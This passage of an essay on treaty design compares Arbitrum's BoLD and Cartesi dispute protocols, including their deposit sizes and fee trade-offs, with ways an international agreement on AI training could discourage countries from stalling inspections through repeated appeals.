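Cartesi, a rival protocol to BoLD, runs the claims through a knockout tournament. Eight false claims could stretch the tournament to five weeks, compared with two weeks under BoLD. But as the number of false claims rises, the honest side's transaction fees grow much more slowly in Cartesi than under BoLD, where they grow in proportion because somebody has to answer all the claims at once.

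The Arbitrum network uses deposits to keep disputes affordable. Anyone who posts a claim must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used in late 2024. The more detailed stages of a dispute require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Honest participants get their deposits back, and attackers lose theirs. Arbitrum based the main deposit on the harm a delay would do. A week's delay would cost users $3.27 million if they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere on the roughly $3.4 billion they had on the network.

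By Arbitrum's estimate, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to one would be safer, but it would require a deposit of a million ether, or $2.56 billion. Honest participants who can't afford the deposits alone can pool their money through a program that doesn't require them to trust each other.

### What a treaty can borrow

BoLD works because every dispute has one answer that can be checked exactly. Two computers that follow the protocol and start from the same data always get the same result, and Ethereum can check the final disputed step itself. No such exact check exists for whether a power record shows forbidden training or heavy everyday use.

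Ethereum also enforces the results of Arbitrum's disputes automatically, moving the deposits without anyone's permission. Alvarez and colleagues assume that Ethereum processes every move correctly, that attackers can delay other people's moves for only a limited time, and that at least one honest party takes part. Even with this automatic enforcement, Arbitrum keeps a committee that can intervene. In a treaty, people have to make the finding and governments have to carry it out, so a country can obstruct either step.

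Some of the design would still be useful. An agreement could require a country to submit all its objections at the start and have inspectors examine them together. In the earlier example, a government gained thirty weeks by offering five explanations one after another, each of which took six weeks to test. If five teams tested them at once, the delay would be six weeks. This would require paying for five teams, which is the same trade-off that BoLD makes. A country that missed a deadline to reply could also lose that point automatically, unless someone had prevented it from replying.

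### Rich stallers and poor objectors

Deposits are harder to apply to treaties, because an honest country can lose an appeal if its records are poor or the judges make a mistake. A rule that the loser pays would therefore punish countries for some honest objections as well as manufactured ones. Honest Arbitrum participants never have to risk a deposit on a doubtful claim, because they can calculate the right answer before posting.

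Setting one charge that works for every country is also hard. In the earlier example, a twelve-month stall had an expected gain of 90 and a cost of 48, so the violator would give up only if it expected an extra charge of more than 42. If finishing the project were worth $100 billion, that would be $42 billion. Suppose a small, innocent country faces a penalty that would cost it $1 billion and has a 60% chance of winning its appeal. Appealing is worthwhile only if the deposit is below $1.5 billion, because above that the 40% chance of losing the deposit outweighs the 60% chance of avoiding the penalty. A deposit large enough to deter the rich violator would make the small country's honest appeal irrational, even if it could raise the money.

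Scaling the deposit to the size of the disputed project would narrow this gap. Making the first appeal free and charging only for later ones would also help, since innocent countries benefit most from the first. A common fund could help poor countries pay for lawyers and technical experts. Trade β Blog reports convergence among WTO members on only one part of dispute settlement reform, access for developing countries, and differences remain even there. The fund's managers would have to reject weak cases, or a rich country could get a poor ally to bring its manufactured objections with the fund's money.

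A cap on appeals deters a rich violator more reliably than a deposit does. A limit of two rounds gives the violator only 70 days, too little to make stalling worthwhile even without an extra charge. If the agreement also freezes the disputed work during the appeal, the violator loses time, which its wealth can't easily replace. But a freeze is harder on countries with few data centers. A country with fifty can work around the loss of one for 70 days, while a country with only one might drop an honest appeal to get its data center running again.
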